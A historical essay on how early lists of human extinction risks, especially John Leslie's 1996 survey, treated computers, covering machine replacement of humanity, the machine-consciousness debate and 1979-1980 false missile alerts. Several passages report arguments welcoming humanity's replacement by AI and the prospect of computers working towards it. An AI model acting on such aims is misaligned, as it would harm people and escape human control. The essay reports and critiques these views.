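# Artificial intelligence in lists of human extinction risks before 2002

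## What the early lists of extinction risks were

Between 1979 and 2001, a few philosophers, science writers and futurists compiled lists of many possible causes of human extinction. They did not always distinguish extinction, the death or disappearance of all human beings, from the collapse of civilisation, which would leave survivors. Several of the lists included computers or robots alongside nuclear war, epidemics and asteroids. The fullest list is in *The End of the World* (1996), by John Leslie, a philosopher at the University of Guelph in Ontario.

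Most earlier writing on the subject had dealt with one danger at a time. *Ripples on the Great Sea of Life* (Beard and Torres, 2024), a history of research on extinction risks, gives the best-known cases. In 1955 Bertrand Russell, Albert Einstein and other scientists warned in a manifesto that a war with hydrogen bombs might end the human race. The marine biologist Rachel Carson wrote about pesticides in *Silent Spring*. People who issue such warnings usually have firsthand knowledge of the danger and want a specific response to it. The founders of the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists*, for example, had worked on the atomic bomb.

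The compiler of a list mostly reports on other people's fields, but he can compare the risks. He has to decide which to include, in what order and at what length, and he can at least try to add them up. Ronald Bracewell, an electrical engineer who reviewed Leslie's book in *Apocalypse sooner or later* (Times Higher Education, 1996), was annoyed that Leslie had not added them up. He objected that one can calculate a combined probability year by year from several separate risks of death, as actuaries do.

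To belong on a list of extinction risks, a disaster must also be able to reach everybody. Bracewell's review gives the example of pollution. Chemicals were already making parts of the world unliveable, but one might expect people in the emptier regions to survive. Leslie's answer was that some effects of pollution are truly global. Every entry needs a similar argument, or it describes a lesser catastrophe.

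### Why the lists multiplied

Nobody could list the causes of human extinction until extinction was considered scientifically possible. Beard and Torres name four obstacles to that idea. Naturalists doubted that any species could die out until Georges Cuvier identified the bones of mammoths and mastodons. Until Darwin, most naturalists also considered humans separate from the rest of nature. Religious accounts largely dominated thinking about the end of the world into the nineteenth century. Finally, scientists agreed on no mechanism that could kill everyone until the second half of the twentieth century, apart from the second law of thermodynamics, which implies that the whole universe slowly runs down.

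Nuclear war was one of the early risks. Physicists first worried that a bomb might ignite the atmosphere, but that worry did not last long. The fear of radioactive fallout lasted longer and lay behind the Russell-Einstein Manifesto of 1955. Attention then shifted from radiation to smoke, partly because of a 1980 proposal by Luis and Walter Alvarez that an asteroid had killed the dinosaurs by throwing up dust that blocked sunlight and stopped photosynthesis. By 1983 the astronomer Carl Sagan and four colleagues had modelled a similar chain of events for nuclear war, in which burning cities send soot into the stratosphere, the surface darkens and cools, and harvests fail around the world. Richard Turco, an atmospheric scientist, named the result "nuclear winter". In October 1983 Sagan told readers of *Parade* magazine that human extinction was a real possibility.

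Many geologists still doubted that mass extinctions had happened and attributed the apparent extinctions to gaps in the fossil record. According to Beard and Torres, they changed their minds because of the Chicxulub crater in Mexico, which researchers identified in 1990 as the site of the impact. Studies in the 1980s had suggested that large volcanic eruptions could also darken the sky, so the same atmospheric physics now supported listing war, asteroids and volcanoes as extinction risks.

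Damage to the ozone layer, which shields the Earth's surface from ultraviolet light, played a similar role. By 1996 Leslie listed both the layer's destruction and the greenhouse effect among risks that were already well recognised. In October 2000 the American science magazine *Discover* published a list by Powell and Martindale (2000), *20 Ways the World Could End*. Four of its eight natural disasters (gamma-ray bursts, solar flares, a reversal of the Earth's magnetic field and floods of lava) do at least part of their harm by damaging the ozone layer. Flooded cities and ruined harvests would not kill everyone, so the entry on global warming goes on to describe a runaway greenhouse effect, in which warming releases more water vapour and carbon dioxide until the Earth resembles Venus. According to the entry, this would probably take a great deal of warming.

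The approach of the year 2000 is a weaker explanation, because most of the evidence for it comes from publishers and reviewers. Routledge advertised Leslie's *The End of the World* as an account of the dangers facing humanity at the coming millennium. The reviewer for Quill and Quire, a Canadian book-trade magazine, placed it in an "atmosphere of doubt" made up of burning rainforests, the Ebola virus, genetic engineering and terrorism. The reviewer for the London Review of Books, in *Apocalypse not just now*, felt obliged to tell readers that Leslie's message owed nothing to revelation or to the year-2000 computer problem. It rested on the doomsday argument, which is that, given our place in the order of all human births, early extinction is more probable than we thought. Powell, who compiled one of the lists, later remarked in *30 Ways the World Could End* (2010) that fashions come and go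 even in the study of the end of the world.

The oldest list came out in 1979, before the dinosaur paper and the work on nuclear winter and two decades before the millennium, so none of these can explain it. The new science and the approaching millennium do help to explain why five more lists followed between 1996 and 2001.

Warnings about machines are older than the early lists of extinction risks. Beard and Torres trace the idea of a catastrophe caused by autonomous machines to Samuel Butler's essay "Darwin Amongst the Machines" (1863). Later, Alan Turing (1951) expected machines to take control at some stage, Norbert Wiener (1960) feared that they might pursue a badly chosen purpose too fast for anyone to intervene, and I. J. Good (1965) described a machine able to design machines better than itself. Turing, Wiener and Good were mathematicians writing about computing and automation, separately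 from the literature on bombs, ozone and asteroids.

### The six texts

Isaac Asimov, a professor of biochemistry better known for his science fiction, published *A Choice of Catastrophes* in 1979. Beard and Torres call it the first book-length non-fiction treatment of the subject, though Routledge claimed "the first comprehensive survey" for Leslie seventeen years later. According to Kirkus Reviews, Asimov separated human extinction from the collapse of civilisation, sorting disasters into five classes by whether they would destroy the universe, the solar system, the Earth, the human race, or only civilisation.

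John Petersen, who wrote *Out of the Blue*, ran the Arlington Institute, which advised the armed forces, other government bodies and corporations on the future. Hieronimus, in *Possibilities*, reports that the book covers 84 possible events and ranks their impact. Petersen called them wild cards. *Wild Cards* (2001), an adaptation of the book for the website KurzweilAI.net, defines these as improbable events with very large effects, global in scope and too quick for institutions to respond to. Many, such as cheap, clean and unlimited energy, are no threat to anyone. Petersen's list comes close to the extinction lists in one group of events, those "too big to let happen", which could leave the planet unable to support advanced life. The book first appeared in 1997; the adaptation gives the date of a reissue, January 2000.

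Bill Joy's essay of April 2000, *Why the future doesn’t need us*, is a borderline example of a list of extinction risks. Joy, chief scientist of the computer company Sun Microsystems, discussed robotics, genetic engineering and nanotechnology, which is the building of machines at the scale of molecules. Markoff (2000), who reported on the essay for the press and put its length at 20,000 words, was struck that such a plea for restraint came from inside the industry. Because the essay discusses three dangers and makes a plea, it is closer to the manifesto of 1955 than to a survey. It belongs here because Joy presented all three technologies, including robotics, as threats to the species.

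The last text began as a talk at a meeting of the Foresight Institute, an organisation concerned with nanotechnology. In May 2001 Nick Bostrom, then a philosopher at Yale, announced on an internet mailing list that the paper was ready to read (Bostrom 2001, *Existential Risks*). In the Foresight Institute's *Paper Analyzes Human Extinction Scenarios*, he asked its readers for comments and wondered whether the draft might become a white paper for the institute.

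| Date | Author | Text | Kind of text | What it sets out |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| October 1979 | Isaac Asimov | *A Choice of Catastrophes* | Popular science book | Five classes of catastrophe, by scale |
| 1996 | Leslie | *The End of the World* | Philosopher's survey and argument | Threats to the survival of the species |
| 1997 | John Petersen | *Out of the Blue* | Futurist's book on planning for surprises | 84 possible events, some of them welcome |
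| April 2000 | Joy | *Why the future doesn't need us* | Magazine essay | Three technologies that threaten humanity |
| October 2000 | Powell and Martindale | *20 Ways the World Could End* | Magazine list | Twenty disasters in four groups |
| May 2001 | Bostrom | *Existential Risks* | Draft of an academic paper | Threats of extinction or of permanently ruined potential |

This account stops with Bostrom's draft because the subject changed afterwards. The finished paper, *Existential Risks* (Bostrom 2002), appeared in the *Journal of Evolution and Technology*, and Beard and Torres date the start of a unified field of research to it. Bostrom also changed what was listed, from extinction risks to existential risks, which he defined as threats of extinction or of a permanent, drastic loss of humanity's potential. A future in which people survive but can never recover what they lost would therefore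 be included. Later writers could adopt or dispute the term "existential risk". In 2003, however, the astronomer Martin Rees still published a book surveying assorted threats in the older manner.

### Three dangers under the word "computer"

Leslie and Bostrom both sorted risks by cause, as the scientists before them had. Beard and Torres think this works only where one cause, or a few, leads to disaster along a simple path. The method suits asteroids very well but computers badly, because a computer can start several chains of events that have little else in common. Leslie's heading, as Bracewell reproduced it, was "Disasters connected with computers", which covers at least three different dangers.

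One risk is that machines trigger a war. A warning system might report missiles that are not there, or the officers in charge might have too little time to check the computer's output, and real missiles are launched in response. A faulty machine could cause this without being intelligent. Because nuclear weapons do the killing, a compiler could just as well list this risk under nuclear war. *How the World Ends* (Powell and Martindale, 2023), a reprint of the *Discover* list, includes accidental nuclear exchange under global war, one entry before the robots, so counting it under artificial intelligence as well would count it twice.

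Another risk is the failure of systems that people depend on. *Wild Cards* includes the collapse of the Internet, caused by a virulent "worm" program or by sabotage. The best-known example was the year-2000 problem, in which programs that stored the year as two digits might misread 2000 as 1900 and stop working. These failures, too, involve machines without intelligence, and the harm grows with the number of things people have connected to them. But it is hard to see how such a failure would kill everyone. People in cities might starve, but those who grow their own food would have a fair chance of surviving. This puts the danger in Asimov's fifth class, unless there is some reason the survivors would die as well.

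In another version of the risk, intelligent machines replace humanity by force, by competition or with human consent. *Risking human extinction* (Leslie 1999) includes among the threats "computers replacing humans entirely, as some people think would be desirable". Replacement needs machines that did not exist when the lists appeared. Powell and Martindale remarked sarcastically that after decades of films and comic books there were still no smart robots. Complete replacement would by definition leave no humans, but, unlike with an asteroid impact, people dispute whether it would be a disaster. The *Discover* entry describes a future in which humans merge with machines, and leaves readers to decide whether that is the end of humanity or its next stage.

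Of the three, only replacement depends on artificial intelligence in any strong sense. A page about false alarms or crashed networks is therefore weak evidence of how seriously its author took intelligent machines, even if its heading contains the word "computer". An item can also be about intelligent machines without describing a danger. *Wild Cards* has an item headed "Artificial Intelligence", on machines that increasingly take on the attributes of sentient beings, but lists it among developments that could set off a wild card and does not specify any harm.

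## John Leslie's 1996 survey and its entry on computers

Leslie's 310-page book *The End of the World* was published in March 1996 and reprinted twice that year. Only two of its seven chapters, "War, Pollution, Disease" and "Other Dangers", describe dangers. The next two are about how to judge risks and why anyone should prolong human history. Two more present and test the doomsday argument. The last is about nuclear revenge and the prisoner's dilemma, in which two parties each do what is best for themselves and both end up worse off than if they had cooperated.

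The parts of the book depend on one another. Reilly (1998), in *The Long View*, explained that the doomsday argument raises a person's existing estimate of a risk and does not prove that the end is near. Leslie therefore needed an initial estimate, which he drew from the dangers he surveyed. In *The end is nigh*, a Times Higher Education article published a month before the book, Leslie (1996) called his starting figure a "guesstimate" but went through the dangers one by one to show where it came from. A danger only had to be plausible enough to add something to that estimate, which may be why Leslie included some that most specialists doubted. For example, he admitted that people expected quark matter to repel ordinary matter rather than consume it, but he kept the danger in because nobody could yet be sure.

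The chapter on ethics also has a practical purpose. Reilly pointed out that human survival might depend on somebody's decision to protect it, which could be as dramatic as whether to launch a nuclear war or as mundane as population policy. Leslie had calculated that the human race would die out by 2400 if everyone had Germany's birth rate. Whoever makes such a decision needs a reason to want the species to continue, and Leslie thought the leading ethical theories did not provide one.

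Reilly considered the ethics by far the most valuable part of the book. He thought the material on dangers was mostly second-hand, and complained that Leslie had piled it up "without much attention to order or plausibility". Bracewell was kinder in the Times Higher Education, calling the two chapters on dangers a substantial resource with enough references for a reader to follow up the details. Bostrom (2009) still counted the book among only three serious ones on threats to humanity's future.

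### The list

Bracewell copied the headings of Leslie's list into his review. The list has 23 numbered entries in three groups, followed by a group of risks from philosophy.

| Group | Entries, in Leslie's order |
|---|---|
| Risks already well recognised | 1 nuclear war; 2 biological war; 3 chemical war; 4 loss of the ozone layer; 5 the greenhouse effect; 6 pollution; 7 disease |
| Often unrecognised: natural disasters | 1 volcanoes; 2 asteroid and comet impacts; 3 an extreme ice age, if the solar system passes through an interstellar cloud; 4 a nearby supernova; 5 other huge explosions in space; 6 the unpredictable breakdown of a complex system; 7 something unknown |
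| Often unrecognised: man-made disasters | 1 people no longer willing to raise children; 2 genetic engineering; 3 nanotechnology; **4 "Disasters connected with computers"**; 5 failure of some other technology, perhaps agriculture, that people had come to need for survival; 6 a new big bang made in a laboratory; 7 a phase transition that destroys everything; 8 extraterrestrials; 9 something unknown |
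| Risks from philosophy | Threats associated with religions; Schopenhauer's pessimism; negative utilitarianism; the prisoner's dilemma |

Leslie lists computers fourth among nine man-made disasters, but the order probably does not rank the dangers. The group starts with unwillingness to rear children and ends with extraterrestrials and a blank entry for whatever nobody has thought of. He seems to have put related subjects next to each other. Genetic engineering, nanotechnology and computers are together, as are the two physics disasters.

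"Often unrecognised" is a judgement about public attention, not about the size of a danger. The label also fits computers imperfectly, because a computer could start a nuclear war, which heads the list of well-recognised risks. The seven well-recognised risks match the title of Leslie's first chapter, so computers fall under "Other Dangers", along with supernovas and grey goo.

The entry on computers also overlaps with neighbouring entries. A failure of the computer networks that people rely on would be a computer disaster, but also the breakdown of a complex system, which Leslie placed among the natural disasters. The entry just after computers is about some *other* branch of technology that had become crucial to survival. The word "other" suggests that he already thought people's lives might come to depend on the technologies listed above it, including computers.

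Early reviewers paid the computer entry little attention. Although Bracewell was an emeritus professor of electrical engineering at Stanford, he printed the heading without comment. He wanted people to worry about population growth. Reilly found a physics disaster, the collapse of a "false vacuum", the most intriguing technological danger, though he thought it fanciful. John Allemang, who reviewed the book for Quill and Quire, mentioned false alarms in military detection systems, but as an example of how detailed and up to date Leslie's information was. A short trade description of the book lists nuclear war, holes in the ozone layer, disease, genetic engineering, asteroids and supernovas, but not computers.

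### What Leslie thought computers might do

In his February 1996 article, Leslie covered the dangers in roughly the same order as in the book, but he moved computers to the end, immediately before philosophy. He discussed nanotechnology first, writing that tiny machines could make more of themselves because they would carry their own miniaturised computers, and that a mistake might end in grey goo. He thought this was probably another two or three centuries away, and that full-sized computers "pose the main threat in the near future".

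In that phrase, Leslie was comparing full-sized computers only with miniaturised ones, and so with nanotechnology, though on its own it could suggest that in 1996 he ranked computers above every other danger. Earlier in the article he had written that the loss of the ozone layer could be disastrous, that greenhouse warming could be fatal and that the danger of accidental nuclear war might be higher than ever, and he took none of this back. "Near" is relative to two or three centuries, and the phrase covers weapons and information systems as well as intelligent machines.

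Leslie began with nuclear weapons, which he said computers control "to a degree kept secret from us". Part of his complaint was that outsiders cannot know how much the armed forces have left to computers. He did not claim that a computer could start a war by itself. His claim about computer control is hard to check because the secrecy that makes the arrangement worrying would also hide any safeguards.

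Leslie wrote only one sentence about information systems, saying that computers govern increasingly important ones and that these might break down catastrophically. He did not explain how such a breakdown would kill everyone, and "catastrophically" could mean extinction or merely the collapse of civilisation.

Leslie gave more space to artificial intelligence than to weapons and information systems together. He reported that people working in the field often expected computers to overtake humans during the coming century. Several suggested that it might be good if computers then replaced all humans, since computers could be happier, longer-lived and smarter. At least one expert had announced that he was working towards this, and Leslie added that computers might soon be working towards it too.

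Until that last remark, the danger in Leslie's account comes entirely from people, who want humanity to disappear and build machines that turn out as planned. Norbert Wiener, by contrast, feared machines with a badly chosen purpose. Among the man-made disasters on Leslie's list, only the unwillingness to rear children resembles the danger from computers, since there too humanity disappears because of what people prefer.

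Leslie made no forecast of his own. He used "often", "several" and "at least one" to give a rough count of other people's opinions, and did not argue that the researchers were right about the date or that computers could overtake humans at all. This is a defensible way to compile a list of risks, because something deserves an entry if competent people expect it and some of them are trying to bring it about. But if the researchers were wrong about what computers could do, their hopes that computers would replace humans would be harmless.

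Leslie named none of these researchers in the article, but he could easily have found examples. Four months earlier, *Superhumanism* (Platt, 1995) had reported in *Wired* magazine that the roboticist Hans Moravec expected robots to reach human intelligence by 2040 and then displace humans, and that he welcomed this. Moravec is an obvious candidate for the expert who was working towards it, though this is a guess.

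*Will Robots Inherit the Earth?*, a 1994 essay by Marvin Minsky, one of the founders of artificial intelligence, helps explain why "longer-lived" was part of the attraction. Minsky observed that better health care had raised average life expectancy to about 75, but that centuries of improvement had left the maximum near 115. He blamed natural selection. Genes spread when their carriers have many descendants, which favours people who reproduce early, and there is usually no advantage in living much longer than it takes to raise one's young. If he was right, medicine would not get people far past 115 as long as they kept the bodies evolution had given them. He proposed that people replace those bodies, and eventually their brains, with something better.

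Some enthusiasts denied that replacement by machines would be extinction. The New Atlantis' *Artificial Intelligence and Human Nature* quotes Gregory Paul and Earl Cox, who predicted in their book *Beyond Humanity* that a better and more competitive organism would crowd us out of our place on Earth. They insisted that this would not be the end of humanity, "only its physical existence as a biological life form". That would be a change of body if a person can survive as a program. Otherwise, everyone would die and the programs would only be imitations of them.

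### Whether the replacements would be conscious

Leslie replied to the enthusiasts in one sentence, writing that it was "far from clear" that computers, however smart, would ever be truly conscious and therefore have lives worth living.

The case for replacing humans with computers depends on the computers being happier. Happiness is a feeling, so a machine that feels nothing cannot be happy, no matter how long it lasts or how well it reasons. Nobody knows whether a computer would feel anything, so replacing humanity with computers might mean giving up 5.7 billion human lives, the world's population in 1996, in exchange for no lives worth living.

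Leslie did not claim that computers could never be conscious, but he thought doubt about it was enough reason not to replace humans with them. That doubt will not stop someone who expects enormous benefits. Let *H* be the value of all future human lives, *V* the value of the machines' lives if the machines are conscious, and *p* the probability that they are. If unconscious machines have lives worth nothing, the expected value of replacement is *p* × *V*, which exceeds *H* whenever *p* is greater than *H*/*V*. If *V* is ten times *H*, a probability just above one in ten is enough. An enthusiast who imagines happy machines spreading through the galaxy could make *V* a million times *H*, and then even a very sceptical reader would have to agree to replacement.

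That calculation is flawed, as Leslie could have pointed out, because it compares only a future of machines alone with a future of humans alone. If both could exist, the expected value would be *H* + *p* × *V*, which is better than replacement for any value of *p*. The enthusiast therefore has to show that humans would be in the way, for instance by using resources that the machines could put to better use. He also has to explain why replacement couldn't wait a few centuries while people tried to find out whether the machines were conscious, since nobody could bring humanity back if they turned out not to be.

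Other philosophers see less reason for doubt than Leslie did. Prinz (2013) summarises David Chalmers's "fading qualia" argument, qualia being the felt qualities of experience, such as the redness of red. In the argument, a surgeon replaces one neuron in your brain with a chip that responds to every signal exactly as the neuron did. This seems unlikely to disturb your consciousness. The surgeon then replaces the other neurons one by one until the whole brain is digital. At every stage you would behave as before and, if asked, deny that anything had changed. If your consciousness had nevertheless disappeared along the way, either it vanished suddenly when one particular neuron was replaced, which is hard to believe, or it faded gradually while you went on sincerely describing vivid experiences that you no longer had. Chalmers finds it more plausible that the digital brain is conscious.

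A follower of Leslie could reply that your denial proves little. The chips do whatever the neurons would have done, so they would produce the same denial whether or not you felt anything. Even if the argument succeeds, it applies only to machines that closely copy the workings of a human brain. It would help people like Minsky, who hoped to replace the brain, but not someone who wanted to leave the Earth to robots designed from scratch, because no series of small substitutions connects you with such a robot. Leslie's doubt is much stronger against such robots than against digital copies of people.

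One could also accept that the machines would feel nothing but deny that this settles whether their lives could be worth living. In an interview with 80,000 Hours, a career advice organisation, the philosopher Andreas Mogensen discussed minds that might be capable of very sophisticated agency without conscious experience, and he found it very hard to know what to make of them. If having aims were enough to give a being interests that others should respect, an unconscious machine's life might go well or badly, and Leslie would have been wrong to infer that it could not be worth living. The researchers Leslie had in mind would still need a new argument, perhaps about achievement or knowledge, because they had promised that the computers would be *happier*, and it is difficult to see what happiness could be without experience.

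Eric Dietrich, another philosopher, offered a different sort of reason in *After The Humans Are Gone*. He was irritated that a History Channel programme had named artificial intelligence among seven possible causes of the end of human life, as though that were bad news. He argued that building intelligent machines and then bringing about our own extinction would be the best thing that could happen, both for humans and for the rest of life on Earth. Leslie's question about consciousness does not affect the claim about the rest of life, because if animals would be better off without us, that would be true whether or not our successors felt anything. To answer Dietrich, Leslie would have had to show that human lives are worth the harm that humans do to other creatures.

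Leslie also had few other grounds for objection if the machines turned out to be conscious and happy. Reilly describes his ethics as utilitarian and reports his complaint that a theory of fairness, such as John Rawls's, gives no reason to prefer a large population to a small one, or even to none. But a wish for many good lives does not require those lives to be human. In Reilly's summary of the long future Leslie hoped for, our species "or conscious entities of its devising" colonises space. If Reilly has him right, Leslie mostly agreed with the enthusiasts about what was valuable and disagreed mainly about the factual question of whether computers can feel.

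The objection that computers might not be conscious can only influence people who are still deciding what to build. If computers were already working to replace humans, as Leslie thought they might soon be, doubting their consciousness would not slow them down. It would only make the prospect bleaker, because there might be no conscious beings left to enjoy the result.

### The philosophers who saw no loss

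Leslie suspected that "bad philosophy" encouraged the wish for replacement, and he was certain that ethical theories on which the extinction of all intelligent life would be no tragedy were bad philosophy. Many philosophers, he wrote, now saw ethics as only a way to prevent conflict among whatever people exist. On their view, people who never come to exist cannot have a right to be born, so if we lost the ozone layer and died out, the generations that would have followed us could have no grievance. Leslie called such doctrines yet another threat to our survival, "assuming that anyone listened to philosophers".

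Even these theories can condemn a nuclear war, which kills people who are already alive. They have much more trouble condemning a gradual replacement by machines. Suppose people come to prefer the company of machines and have fewer children each generation, until no children are born. Nobody dies early, and nobody quarrels. A philosopher who thinks ethics exists to reduce conflict has nothing to object to, although humanity ends as completely as it would in a war.

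Grouping these philosophers with the enthusiasts for replacement is a little misleading, though. The enthusiasts wanted to bring about a future full of happy computers. Since those computers do not exist yet, the enthusiasts were counting the happiness of merely possible beings as a reason to act, which the philosophers refused to do. Nobody can consistently use both arguments. Leslie agreed with the enthusiasts that lives which have not yet begun give us a reason to act now.

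Negative utilitarianism, which Leslie placed among the risks from philosophy, is a more awkward case for him. Its followers care only, or mainly, about reducing suffering. Reilly mentions ethicists who argue that it would be better to have no human population at all, since any population will include some unhappy people. Leslie rejected a planet of computers because he doubted they would be conscious, but someone who accepts that argument could welcome it for the same reason, since machines that feel nothing do not suffer. To answer this view, Leslie needed a separate argument that happiness counts for something and can outweigh misery.

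This helps explain why an ethical argument appears in a list of physical dangers. Such an argument can weaken people's motive for preventing a disaster, and in the case of replacement it might even give them a motive for causing one.

### The shorter list of 1999

Three years later Leslie published another paper, *Risking human extinction*, whose abstract contains a condensed list. Of his three dangers from computers, only the replacement of humans remains, again with the remark that some people would welcome it. The abstract omits computer control of nuclear weapons and the breakdown of information systems, although worry about the year-2000 problem peaked that year.

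Leslie gave no reason in the abstract for the change. He may have been saving space. He also left out volcanoes, asteroids and supernovas, so he was not singling out computers. But the choice makes sense for a list of ways the human race might end, because nuclear war was already on the list and, of the other two dangers, only replacement would be sure to leave no survivors.

In 1999 Leslie still described the danger from computers partly as a matter of what people want, and he listed it between nanotechnology and physics disasters. He referred readers to a recent book by the Astronomer Royal for the disaster that might follow from an experiment at very high energies, but for computers he mentioned only "some people". The abstract omits the doubt about machine consciousness. Its list ends, as his 1996 article did, with the many philosophers who see no duty to keep the human race in existence.

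Computers are less visible in Leslie's later publications. The full headline of *'Doom soon' scenarios* (Leslie, 2002) mentions pollution, germ war, a scalar disaster and mistakes with mice, but an editor may have written it, so it is weak evidence of what Leslie himself thought important. In the abstract of *The risk that humans will soon be extinct* (Leslie, 2010), published in *Philosophy*, he named germ warfare and environmental collapse and referred to the rest as "many another factor". He still urged readers to resist philosophers who argue that human extinction would be no tragedy.

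## Computers as a cause of accidental nuclear war and system breakdown

Leslie dropped two computer dangers from his 1999 list, accidental nuclear war and the breakdown of information systems, and these were the ones with a record of actual failures. The computer scientist Alan Borning reviewed the public evidence about the computers used to warn American and Soviet leaders of an attack in *Computer System Reliability and Nuclear War* (1987).

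### Short warnings and quick launches

In the 1980s a missile fired from the Soviet Union would have taken about 30 minutes to reach the United States. Satellites could detect the heat of its engine within seconds, and computers could turn the signal into usable data within minutes. Radars in Alaska, Greenland and Britain would then detect the missile about halfway through its flight. That left about 15 minutes to compare the satellite and radar data, decide whether the attack was real and choose a response. Missiles from submarines near the coast would arrive sooner, and NATO's Pershing II missiles in Europe would have given Soviet leaders 12 minutes or less. The armed forces could not avoid the risk of computer error by giving up computers, because nobody could analyse the data by hand that quickly.

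The shortage of time was most dangerous under a policy of launch-on-warning, in which a country fires back on the evidence of its sensors, before any enemy warhead has exploded. Planners considered this policy because missiles had become accurate enough to threaten other missiles in their silos. According to Borning, the American Titan II was accurate to 1,300 metres and the newer Minuteman III to 280 metres. A country that waited might lose its land-based missiles. Launching on warning would get them out of their silos before the attack arrived, but would leave no time to find out whether the warning was false.

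Officials were evasive about whether they had a policy of launching on warning. The Soviet defence minister denied in 1983 that his country was adopting it, and American generals described it as an option. Bruce Blair, a former launch control officer, testified that the United States was in practice "operationally geared for launch on warning". The National Security Archive (2019), which publishes declassified documents, reports that one White House critic of the idea, William Odom, an officer on the national security staff, argued in autumn 1979 that the warning systems were "just not good enough". That October, a radar mistook part of an old rocket, about to fall out of orbit, for a missile launched off Oregon, and the Pentagon telephoned Odom at four in the morning. In *Colonel Odom's "Chilling" Four A.M. Phone Call* (National Security Archive, 2022), he recalls wondering what to do with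 "the remaining four or five minutes".

The physicist Richard Garwin thought a limited version of launch on warning could be safe. He proposed launching about 50 unarmed missiles and arming them by coded signal in flight. He calculated that even if the missiles received 1,000 stray signals a minute, the chance that one would match the code would shorten the average human life by less than a tenth of a second. Borning accepted the arithmetic but said that it left out everything else that might go wrong. Soviet radar operators, for instance, would see 50 missiles coming and could not tell that they were unarmed. Garwin's plan also relied on satellites alone, without waiting for radar to confirm the warning.

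### The false alerts of 1979 and 1980

On 9 November 1979 the screens at NORAD, the joint American and Canadian command that watches for missile attacks, showed a mass attack, with more than 200 missiles coming from submarines. Staff had loaded a test tape of a simulated attack into a computer that, through human error, was feeding the live warning system. Harold Brown, the defence secretary, explained the incident to President Carter in a memorandum forwarded by Odom in *NORAD False Alarm* (1979). The satellites and radars were working normally and had detected no missiles. Officers at other command posts noticed the contradiction within a minute, and a conference of senior officers judged the attack false in less than six minutes. By then ten fighters and the president's airborne emergency command post had taken off. Brown wrote that no nuclear forces had gone on higher alert.

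Other accounts are more alarming. According to a National Security Archive headline, 1,400 missiles appeared on the screens and NORAD concluded after eight minutes that an attack was under way. Kimball (2019), of the Arms Control Association, writes that American bombers and missiles went on full alert. Brown was well placed to know what the nuclear forces had done, though he was also defending his own department. The difference between six and eight minutes matters because Brown once wrote that a missile from a submarine could destroy Washington with no more than ten minutes' warning.

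A faulty chip set off the alerts of the following June. *Recent False Alerts from the Nation's Missile Attack Warning System*, by Senators Hart and Goldwater (1980), describes the events of 3 June 1980. At 2.26 that morning, a display at Strategic Air Command, which controlled the American bombers and land-based missiles, showed two submarine-launched missiles heading for the United States. Eighteen seconds later it showed more. Officers telephoned NORAD, which had no sign of a launch, but the duty controller still sent the bomber crews to their aircraft to start the engines. The display cleared and then showed Soviet land-based missiles. Soon screens at the Pentagon also showed an attack from submarines.

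The duty officer at the Pentagon called a threat assessment conference, the second of three levels of alarm, mainly to make sure everyone knew there was no attack. The third level would have brought in the president, and nobody had ever used it. The Pacific airborne command post took off in response to the conference, as a routine precaution. Borning says the alert lasted three minutes and 12 seconds. The Department of Defense's *False Missile Alert* (1980), a memorandum from Brown to Carter with a timeline of the incident, puts the end of the conference 32 minutes after the first false display.

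NORAD continually sent messages to the other command posts to check that the lines were working. These messages had the same format as a real attack warning, with zeros where the numbers of missiles would go. The faulty chip, in a small computer that prepared the messages, began changing some of the zeros to 2s at random, so the display at Strategic Air Command jumped from 2 missiles to 200 and later to 2,020. The messages also lacked the standard checks that let a receiving computer detect altered data.

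Officers recognised the alert as false because the sensors had detected nothing, the numbers did not follow the pattern of a plausible attack, and screens at different command posts showed different attacks. NORAD's own screens received their data by another route, so they never showed the false missiles. This difference helped expose the error, but it also meant that NORAD could not see what it was sending to everyone else.

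NORAD then ran the system in the same configuration to reproduce the fault, which recurred on 6 June. A program added after the first alert failed to stop the false messages, and bomber crews started their engines again. Afterwards NORAD changed the test messages so they no longer resembled attack warnings, and added a display of what it was transmitting.

### How close the alerts came to war

Hart and Goldwater concluded that the United States had "in no way" been close to unleashing nuclear war. The computers had been wrong, but people had evaluated the evidence correctly. *NORAD's Missile Warning System* (1981), a report by the GAO, whose auditors work for Congress, was harsher. It concluded that the false messages had "nearly caused an international crisis" and that the failures had been preventable. Both conclusions can be right, because Soviet observers might have noticed American crews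 preparing their bombers and put their own forces on alert, which American officers could then have taken as confirmation of the false warnings. The Pentagon said it had seen no such Soviet response. An assistant secretary of defence replied "I'm going to duck that question" when asked whether alerts might escalate in this way.

The alerts are weaker evidence about computers than they first appear. Between January 1979 and June 1980, officers held 147 conferences, about two a week, on signals that might have meant a threat to North America. Only four led to a threat assessment conference. Two of those concerned real objects, the falling rocket and a Soviet training launch, and computers caused the other two. GAO's 1985 testimony, *Tactical Warning and Attack Assessment System*, reported that false events had continued after the repairs.

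The alerts also happened in peacetime, when officers had little reason to expect an attack. Borning agreed that the United States had been nowhere near launching its missiles, and thought an isolated computer error was probably not a main cause of risk. He was more worried about several things going wrong at once during a crisis. One night in November 1956, during fighting in Egypt and Hungary, American commanders in Europe received reports of unidentified jets over Turkey, 100 Soviet fighters over Syria, a British bomber shot down and a Soviet fleet on the move. The jets turned out to be swans and the other reports also had innocent explanations, but together they looked like the start of a war.

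Nobody can test a warning system properly under such conditions, because that would require a real crisis. Borning could not find out whether Soviet systems had failed in similar ways, but they had. According to The World's *Declassified document casts a new light on Soviet war scare in 1983* (2015), a malfunctioning Soviet system indicated in September 1983 that American missiles were approaching, and only a night-shift officer who doubted the warning prevented retaliation. That account may exaggerate one man's power to start a war, but the incident is closer to the case Borning feared, since two months later a war scare led the Soviet Union to put its nuclear forces on alert.

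### Information systems and the year 2000

Borning's paper also describes the complete collapse in October 1980 of the ARPANET, an American military network from which the internet later developed. A hardware fault had made one process use up the resources that others needed. The network's designers had meant it to survive any single fault, and it had run for years before this weakness appeared.

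A more serious breakdown could spread because essential systems also depend on one another. Banks need telephone lines, telephone exchanges need electricity, and power companies need computers to match supply to demand. The usual protection is to keep a spare. If a computer has a 1 in 1,000 chance of failing on a given day, two that fail independently have a 1 in 1,000,000 chance of both failing that day. But if both have the same fault, the spare may be useless. Borning mentions a 1975 fire at the Browns Ferry nuclear plant in Alabama, where a single burning cable tray disabled many backup safety systems.

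The year-2000 problem was a fault of this kind on a huge scale. In 1999, a program that stored years as two digits would calculate the age of someone born in 1965 as 99 minus 65, or 34. In 2000, it would calculate 00 minus 65 and get minus 65. Some programs might then stop, and others might carry on with wrong answers. A spare computer running the same program would make the same mistake at the same time. Everyone knew the date in advance, but repairs were also risky. Borning quotes an estimate that a correction to a program usually has a 20 to 50 per cent chance of introducing a new error.

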